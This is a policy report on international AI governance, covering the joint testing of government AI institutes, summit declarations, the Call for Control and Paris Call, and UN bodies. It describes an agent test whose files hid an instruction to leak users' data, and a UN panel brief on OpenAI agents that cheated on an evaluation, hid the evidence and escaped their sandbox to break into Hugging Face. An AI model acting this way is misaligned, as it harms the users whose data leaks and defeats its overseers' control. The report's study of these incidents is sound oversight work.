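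Company agreements help governments that already work together. Early access from Anthropic made the first UK-US test possible. Microsoft has parallel agreements with the UK and US institutes, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents them as part of a wider effort that includes the Network. This is Microsoft's description of its own work, but parallel agreements do make it easier for two institutes to test the same model.

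Agreements with AI developers have done less for states outside the Network. The US, the UK, Japan and South Korea are the four governments whose institutes have agreements with OpenAI, and all of them belong to the Network. Companies have good reason to choose institutes that already know how to test, and a state without one has little to offer them. Its best way to interest them may be to offer a test they can't easily build themselves, such as one in a language that few of their engineers speak.

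## How does the network of government AI institutes deal with countries outside it?

The Network has published no rule for admitting new members and has admitted none since its launch in November 2024. It publishes testing methods and data, and it invited scientists from other governments to its first meeting. Non-member states can therefore follow a good part of the work, but they have no obvious way to join.

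### Who got a seat

The Network originated at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The statement doesn't define a key partner or explain how other states can become one.

When the Network first met, in San Francisco that November, its membership differed from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy had signed but got no seats of their own, although CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) had counted them as potential members because they signed. Kenya was the only one of the ten members that had not signed. Representation through the EU can't explain why Germany and Italy have no seats, since the EU also represents France, which has its own.

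The American fact sheet on the Network's launch doesn't explain these differences. The members call themselves "technical organisations" in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so a state probably needs a working institute or office before they will consider it. Kenya's example is of limited use to other applicants because Kenya joined before the Network had started work.

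The U.S. Department of Commerce called the ten "initial members", which suggests the founders expected more to join. It also said the members would discuss governance and structure in San Francisco. If they agreed on an admission procedure there, they have not published it. The AI Security Institute named the same ten after the Network's meeting in July 2026, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still listed ten in November. Without a published rule, a newcomer presumably has to persuade all or most of the existing members, and it can't know in advance what they will ask for.

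The network's founders made "global inclusion" one of their four priorities, and the launch package included $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, for AI work in its partner countries. The Trump administration closed USAID the following year.

### What the members tested together

Members have published three joint tests. In the first, they compared how three institutes tested the same model. In the second, they worked towards a common way of testing safeguards across languages and checked how well an AI model could grade the answers. The third was about methodological problems in testing agents.

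| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Two unnamed models as agents, two more in the cyber tests |
| Subject | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
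| Also ran models | None documented | Australia | Australia, EU, France, Korea |
| Took part, with no model runs documented | Other members gave input, but the report doesn't name them | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, Korea, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths questions. The American and British teams scored it at 96.4 and 94.8 per cent, and the Singaporean team at 89.9. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then exchanged code and output logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

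The scores on the reading test were even further apart, from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the US, although no team had made a mistake. The American team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step.

In the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and tested whether the models would help with harms such as violent crime or the disclosure of private data. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, within about 10 to 15 per cent. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning, which a careless grader could mistake for a refusal, and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

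The third exercise tested agents and was harder because the members had to translate the agents' tools as well as the tasks. In one type of task, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, one model handled 46 per cent of tasks safely and the other 23 per cent. Each language had only 156 tasks and a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

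The poor performance of the automated grading matters more for other countries. Members had two further AI models grade the agents' behaviour and compared the grades with those of human reviewers. The models and the reviewers disagreed in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the language, and generally disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the reviewers. A government whose citizens speak these languages can't rely on an automated safety score, even one from a reputable institute.

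Faults in the test environment can also mislead evaluators. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the cyber part of the exercise, models hit bugs in their virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

### What a seat is worth

Joining doesn't put a new member on an equal footing with the founders. Adan and colleagues used the reports on all three exercises to record what each institute did, and found no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of them. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

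Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 it graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By July it had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that matter in its region to the test. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them using its own framework. Kenya is also missing from the Australian government's list of attendees at the directors' meeting that month.

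Canada was in much the same position, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The two institutes may have preferred this division of work, and a report written mostly by the lead institutes may leave out some of what the others did. Still, a state that wants to join the network to learn how to run its own tests should ask, before it joins, for a part in running tests.

The gap is wider for countries outside the network. Members tested Hindi and Telugu without India taking part. The pilot also included Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria, but no African institute had a documented part in analysing the results. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the poor grading in such languages, but the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the grading tools.

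### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its present, much longer name at a members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The US had been the network's first chair, and Britain now became Network Coordinator, a role in which it helps shape the common work and leads the drafting of guidance. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

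UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network's members published in February 2026. For example, the members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including whether an evaluator needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real-world harm.

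In July NAAIMES, as the Network is called for short, completed its first guidance for independent evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the evaluator through a test in order:

- define the ability to be measured, and choose an existing test that measures it and isn't already too easy for the best models;
- try different prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, and write down each change;
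- score every model by the same criteria, and check the automated grader against human judgement on a sample of answers;
- keep logs, and look for faults in the test itself.

This is useful advice for beginners, and the members expect new evaluators to start with automated tests. But the guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It covers agents only briefly, though the members plan to give them particular attention next.

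The simplest explanation for the new name is that the Network is retreating from safety under American pressure. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name, and in 2026 it removed the word from the name of the institute's consortium of companies and universities, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. The Network's agenda has also narrowed. At Seoul the signatories had suggested monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", and at the launch the members adopted a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. The 2026 documents are about measurement methods. Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025.

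However, the Network's joint work was about measurement from the beginning. Its first exercise, which used school maths, took place under the old name, while a Democratic administration chaired the Network. In all three exercises, the members said that method mattered more than results. The last published test also came five months before the renaming, so the renaming alone can't have ended the series.

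A technical focus may also have kept the US in the network. The American institute took no part in the July 2025 exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting in December and publicised the agreement in February. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the agreement as reflecting the institute's own draft guidance. These events are consistent with a bargain in which the other members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name to keep the US, whose companies build most of the leading models. They don't prove there was one, since neither the British nor the American announcement mentions such a condition.

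The technical reading probably explains the testing work better, because that work changed little. But the Network has since published nothing that visibly continues the idea of monitoring incidents together. This is a loss for outside states, because a country that has just found a foreign agent in its health portal needs a warning system more than advice on prompts.

### India and China

No new state had joined the network eleven months after it took a less political name, though the change could in principle make joining easier. India and China, the two most important countries outside the network, never seem to have objected to the word "safety". India announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, designed to work through universities and research centres instead of one central laboratory. In February 2025, Chinese experts at the Paris summit presented the China AI Safety and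 Development Association as their country's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

India looks like the easier of the two to admit. It has good relations with most of the members, and the Network planned to meet at the summit India hosted in February 2026. The July 2025 exercise had no Indian institute to check the grading in Hindi and Telugu, and India could supply one. It isn't public whether India has ever asked for a seat or what it would want in return for joining.

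China's case is harder. Its association brings together existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, so it is unclear who would speak for the government or carry out a promised test. The larger obstacle is political. NIST says the American institute takes part in the Network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". As long as that is the stated purpose, the US seems unlikely to agree to a Chinese seat.

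### What outsiders can do without a seat

States outside the Network can attend some of its events, as scientists from non-member governments did in San Francisco. Members now tend to meet alongside large research conferences, so researchers from non-member governments may already be in the same city. Guests can raise problems and get to know the testers, but nothing published gives them a say in what the members adopt.

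Countries outside the network can also repeat some of its tests. The prompts and measures from the February 2025 exercise are public on Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software, and the full report explains how members translated the prompts and graded the answers. An institute in Indonesia, for example, could translate the prompts into Indonesian, run them on a model that anyone can download, and have native speakers grade the answers. A small team could start with a light test and go further only if the first results could change a decision, as France's institute recommends in an essay that accompanied the July 2026 guidance.

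Such a test could make newer models look safer than they are, because developers may have trained them on the published prompts. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. A team working alone also has no other team's code to compare with its own. Singapore's experienced team got a maths score more than six points too low, and discovered the error only because two other institutes had run the same questions.

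A state outside the Network can get that kind of check if just one member is willing to run the same test and exchange logs. If Norway asks AISI for a test on a public model, it should ask for the logs too.

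## What do summits and open declarations achieve?

A government needs a technical team to get much out of the Network, but it can join a declaration just by signing it. Declarations therefore reach many more states than the institutes. Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, each of which ended in at least one declaration. Two smaller groups issued their own in autumn 2026. None of these texts creates legal duties, so their value depends on who signs, how specific the promises are and whether anybody follows them up.

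### Who signed what

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little beyond supporting research, identifying the risks they all worried about and meeting again. Still, the declaration was much more specific about frontier risk than the only later summit declaration that both the United States and China signed, in New Delhi.

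South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and the statement of intent that led to the Network. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement saying that, by the next summit in France, they would work out the thresholds at which a model's abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon, pose a severe risk. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

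The Paris summit of February 2025 was much bigger, with participants from more than 100 countries according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 countries as signatories, while Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* counts 61. Part of the gap may come from the EU and the African Union Commission, which also signed. China signed, but the United States and Britain declined. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

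India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement suggests that the declaration committed countries to very little.

| Text | States that signed | United States | China | Most specific promise or demand on frontier risk |
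|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support a research network on frontier safety |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | Yes | No | Develop a network of safety institutes (in the attached statement) |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Nothing new; it notes what companies had promised earlier |
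| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | A voluntary shared collection of testing tools and good practice |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | No | No | Demand mandatory testing before release and shared incident reports |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6, with companies and civil society groups | No | No | Set up a common framework for testing and publish non-sensitive results |

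### Does a wider signature bring a weaker text?

The texts at the two ends of the table support the idea. Six states signed the most detailed text, and the two texts with the most signatures contain almost nothing on frontier risk. Parmy Olson made this complaint about the first Paris text at the time. Her Bloomberg Opinion column, *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, contrasted the text's hazy goals with the Bletchley and Seoul summits, where large AI companies had agreed to let government institutes test their systems.

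The cases in the middle of the table do not fit the pattern. At Seoul, the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement made a more specific promise than the ten that signed the leaders' declaration. The ministers' statement also went further than the Bletchley Declaration, which had almost the same number of signatories. China's absence may have made that easier, or officials may have used the six months between the two summits to work out what they wanted.

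The host's choice of subject probably matters at least as much as the number of signatures. Britain called its meeting an "AI Safety Summit". France called its own an "AI Action Summit", and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Olson found that the 799-word statement dealt mostly with economic opportunities. Most states have no frontier developer to regulate, but all of them want growth, so a host that wants 60 signatures has reason to choose economic subjects, which can weaken the text before any state objects to it.

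The Paris statement was no tougher than the one from Seoul, even though the United States signed in Seoul and refused to in Paris. This suggests that reluctant signatories are not the only reason such statements are weak.

### How a host gets a declaration

A summit's host first decides whom to invite. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians, and China signed the general declaration. On the second day, Britain limited the discussion of safety testing to a smaller group of governments and companies that excluded China. Britain thus had a broad text for everyone and a more practical one for those it trusted to discuss testing.

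Before a summit, officials circulate a draft declaration and the invited governments ask for changes, but there is no vote. A government that dislikes the final wording can decline to sign, so it has leverage only if the host badly wants its signature. In Paris the host faced conflicting objections. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against regulation that would hold AI back, as Aktuálně.cz reported, while a British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to Olson. Firmer wording on governance might have won Britain over, but it would have made an American signature even less likely.

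Side agreements, especially those with companies, avoid some of these problems. At Seoul, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would judge a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government in the summit series has signed anything as strict. The promise was voluntary, but the companies could carry it out themselves, and Zhipu could join even though the Chinese government had not signed the ministers' statement.

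Finally, the host hands over to the next one. Co-chairing can help, because the incoming host sees how the drafts develop and gets to know the other delegations. Britain co-hosted Seoul, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before it hosted its own. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. But a new host doesn't have to keep its predecessor's promises on the agenda. The Seoul ministers had left their thresholds for France to take up, but France had other priorities, and there was no permanent secretariat to raise the issue again.

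### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland needed no summit of their own to launch a call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, because leaders were already gathering for the UN General Assembly. According to A News, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that worries among people from AI companies had prompted the initiative. The one-page official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is dated 21 September. It refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

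The leaders first ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Companies can promise to test their models, but only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, and none of the leaders promises a law.

The signatories want common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents from governments and regional organisations. They also want countries "across all regions" to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. That may be the most useful line in the text for states outside the Network. Five of the Network's ten members signed it, and they could act on that line by giving South Africa or Moldova a part in the next joint test.

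The leaders' last demand is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". The leaders give no values for these thresholds, more than two years after ministers in Seoul said they would work them out. The Straits Times noted that they also do not ask for a slowdown in AI development. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call the day it launched, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

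### Who endorsed the Call, and who did not

The official list of 21 September has 22 names. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and the other 21 leaders represent 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

- Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain;
- Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

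Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Turkey and the Emirates, and heads of state or government for the rest.

France is not on this list. Press reports don't always match the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later, perhaps because another country had joined. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, although the list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the Emirates.

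Most of the world's frontier developers are based in the absent states. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) names the United States, China, Britain and France as absent, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* adds India, Japan and South Korea. Half of the Network's members are therefore missing, including Britain, its coordinator. American and Chinese leaders were due to discuss AI with each other that same week.

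The Call's sponsors handled the trade-off between breadth and content differently. They got specific demands and a geographically varied list of supporters by doing without the states whose companies would have to meet those demands. Kazakhstan, for example, gives up nothing by asking for mandatory tests of models that American and Chinese companies build.

### What has followed since

Canada had gathered ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, three days before the launch. Such a meeting lets ministers compare positions before their leaders commit themselves, but uninvited states have nothing to sign afterwards unless the ministers publish a text. Canada later signed the Call and, in November, the Paris Call. The Paris Call credits five earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, but the ministers' meeting is not among them.

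The Call's sponsors held a follow-up meeting online on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint statement at the end, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). At least 11 of those countries had not been on the launch list. One was Romania, whose foreign minister offered to share his country's experience, particularly in thematic groups. The coalition hasn't necessarily grown by 11, because attending a meeting is easier than endorsing a text. But unlike a signature alone, thematic groups would give officials regular work to do together.

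Twelve days later, Macron held a meeting in Paris and online with about 50 participants, including leaders from eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and executives from seven companies. The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Call for Control as part of the groundwork, although France had not been among that earlier call's first signatories.

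Its promises are more detailed than those of any earlier declaration in the table. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models, building on the Network's work, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Clear liability could matter a great deal to a country in Australia's position after the Medicare breach.

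Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The list of signing states is much shorter than the guest list. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the talks but are not listed as signatories, and no EU official appears on the list of participants.

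Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise and intends to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. That would bring the subject to a forum that includes the United States, China and India.

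Norway and Bahrain are not represented in the Network, but the Paris Call gives them a share in a testing framework that will build on the Network's methods. This is a more practical way to include them than the large summit declarations were. However, the framework depends on institutes whose governments haven't signed the Call, above all the British and American ones. Britain has kept working with Norway separately. In a joint statement of intent on 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, the two governments agreed to look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could reinforce cooperation in international forums.

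### Do texts that bind no one matter?

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the Call aims at the wrong problem because governments are losing control of the companies, not the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He argues that the reckless behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

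The Paris Call has met similar criticism, although companies signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks enforcement power. As Libnanews points out, the French communiqué sets no timetable or penalties. A company could therefore wait until 2030 to build its shutdown mechanism and still keep its promise.

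Spielkamp is right that enforcement would work faster where a government is willing. The European Commission doesn't need Kazakhstan's agreement to apply its own law, and von der Leyen gives up nothing by signing a declaration if the Commission then fails to enforce that law. But enforcement relies on the EU and the US. Moldova would have little hope of successfully prosecuting an American executive, and if neither power acts, a declaration is one of the few ways it has to put pressure on them.

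Defenders of open declarations reply that these texts identify a coalition and set an agenda. Some evidence supports both claims. Five of the six states that signed the Paris Call had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, so the earlier list did predict who would make more detailed promises. Both texts also include independent evaluation and incident reporting, so the agenda carried over. It is harder to show that the Call for Control caused any of this. Those five governments probably cared about frontier risk already, and Macron had been discussing AI with company leaders since the G7 summit in Évian in June.

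The Seoul statement of intent led to a working Network within six months because the signatories had institutes, or were setting them up, that could do the work. The ministers' promise to define thresholds depended on the next host taking it up, and it lapsed. Both promises were non-binding and were made within a day of each other, so legal force can't explain the difference. The explanation may well be that the first promise had people whose job was to continue the work.

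On that evidence, the Call is most likely to succeed with shared incident reporting, which the governments that signed could begin among themselves. The proposed institution is much less certain because it depends on UN members taking it up. When governments meet in Geneva in 2027, observers can easily check whether the signatories have published test results in the Paris Call's repository.

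## What can the United Nations and treaties open to all states add?

The Call for Control asks UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI. The UN already has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments, and both include countries that the Network leaves out. Neither body tests models or can oblige a state to do anything. The only AI treaty meant to bind states is the Council of Europe's, which most of the world can't join yet.

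### From two resolutions to two bodies

The UN General Assembly can create bodies and appoint people to them, but its resolutions on AI don't bind states. In March 2024 it adopted the first one, a US draft, by consensus, according to China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Assembly asked states to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. China co-sponsored the text. In July 2024 the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries access AI, which 140 countries supported, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

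The United States and China probably won each other's support by leaving out what divided them most. Both texts cover only non-military AI, and both present cooperation as a way to help poorer countries develop. China could accept the American wording on human rights because each government would judge its own systems. The Chinese text included a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip exports, but it didn't require Washington to lift any of them. Neither text set limits for the most capable models.

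In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a political text on technology, to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details. The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so even the United States did not insist on a vote then, but it did less than six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members.

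### Who sits on the panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and don't represent their governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates, as IISD, a Canadian think tank, reported. More than 2,600 people applied. According to AP (2026), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 people, including two Americans and two Chinese.

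The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

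The AI panel publishes its findings without UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish faster, and governments cannot weaken its wording. But because no government has accepted the findings, they are easier to ignore.

The panel's independence will also depend on how it works with its secretariat. The UN's digital technologies office, which helped screen the candidates, also helps coordinate the secretariat. The panel says the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work. Britain asked the members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. Publishing them would let outsiders check the panel's claim of independence.

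### What the Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

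The session ended with a summary by the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits;
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection;
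- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

This list would be of little use to a government worried about frontier models. None of the four areas includes a ban on particular uses of AI. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked the chairs to include such bans, among them one on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

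Experts at a Brookings forum later that month were more positive about the session. Several called it a glass half full, and more than one thought that governments from the Global South had their first real chance to shape AI governance. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. It has no mandate after that. Unless the Assembly extends it, the panel set up to inform the Dialogue will outlast it, because the panel's members serve until February 2029.

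### The panel's brief on loss of control

The panel has been more direct about frontier risk than the Dialogue. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous system.

The brief distinguishes mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge from failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. The first kind becomes less common as systems improve, but the second gets worse because a more capable system is better at pursuing that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's view that the incident is a documented example of the second kind. The agents set out to cheat on an evaluation, hid the evidence and left their restricted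 environment to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) also gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Both explanations can be true, because better network isolation would have stopped these agents without removing their tendency to cheat. The panel also doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them.

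The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, rather than investigating the incident itself. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It makes no recommendations, but describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar risks.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, finds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. For example, Australia knew about an incident involving its health portal, and two researchers knew about one involving a German website. Somebody has to put such cases together, and a body that every state can report to would see more of them than ten institutes would.

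### The panel and the International AI Safety Report

When governments created the panel, they already had a shared scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it too.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Request from governments at Bletchley in November 2023 |
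| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | About 100 experts, whom the chair leads |
| State backing | 117 states voted for the members; the United States voted against | About 30 countries, China among them, nominated advisers, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Staff | A UN secretariat | Britain's AISI |
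| Recommendations | None | None |

The safety report is better suited to technical officials because it covers fewer subjects and AISI's staff work on frontier models. The UN panel has to cover child safety, jobs, culture and the environment in a single annual report. A government in Africa or Latin America may still trust the panel more, since the General Assembly chose its members and Britain doesn't run its office.

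Both reports find that developers and governments have gaps in how they measure and reduce risks before a model's release. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because Bengio leads both and they draw on much of the same research. It is still useful to diplomats, because an official who raises deceptive behaviour in AI agents can point to a UN document instead of a British one.

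There is some evidence that a shared report can influence states that are not yet partners. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings forum said the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. Chinese drafters could have arrived at the same categories independently, but governments that classify risks the same way have one less disagreement to resolve before they can compare incidents.

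### Joining the Council of Europe's convention

Unlike the UN's AI initiatives, the Council of Europe's convention on AI would place legal duties on its parties. It is open for signature by the Council's 46 members, the EU and the non-members that helped write it, such as the United States and Japan.

Any other state can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites it. The Committee must first consult the parties and get the consent of every one of them, so a single party can keep a state out. The convention binds an invited state about three months after the state completes its own approval process and deposits a formal document.

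Nobody can use this route yet, because only the EU had ratified by October 2026. Four more ratifications are needed. The EU isn't a member of the Council, so at least three of the four must come from Council members.

The convention has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and a party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption covers much of what happens inside a frontier laboratory. If an agent enters a health portal during testing, lawyers could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, but the harm would already have happened.

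Each party also decides how to deal with private companies, so a state could join and still regulate its AI developers lightly. For a state that wants help with frontier risk, the most useful part of the convention is probably its planned conference of the parties, where governments will have to meet and report on what they have done. Those reports will cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with little on whether a model can break into a network.

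### What universal membership is worth

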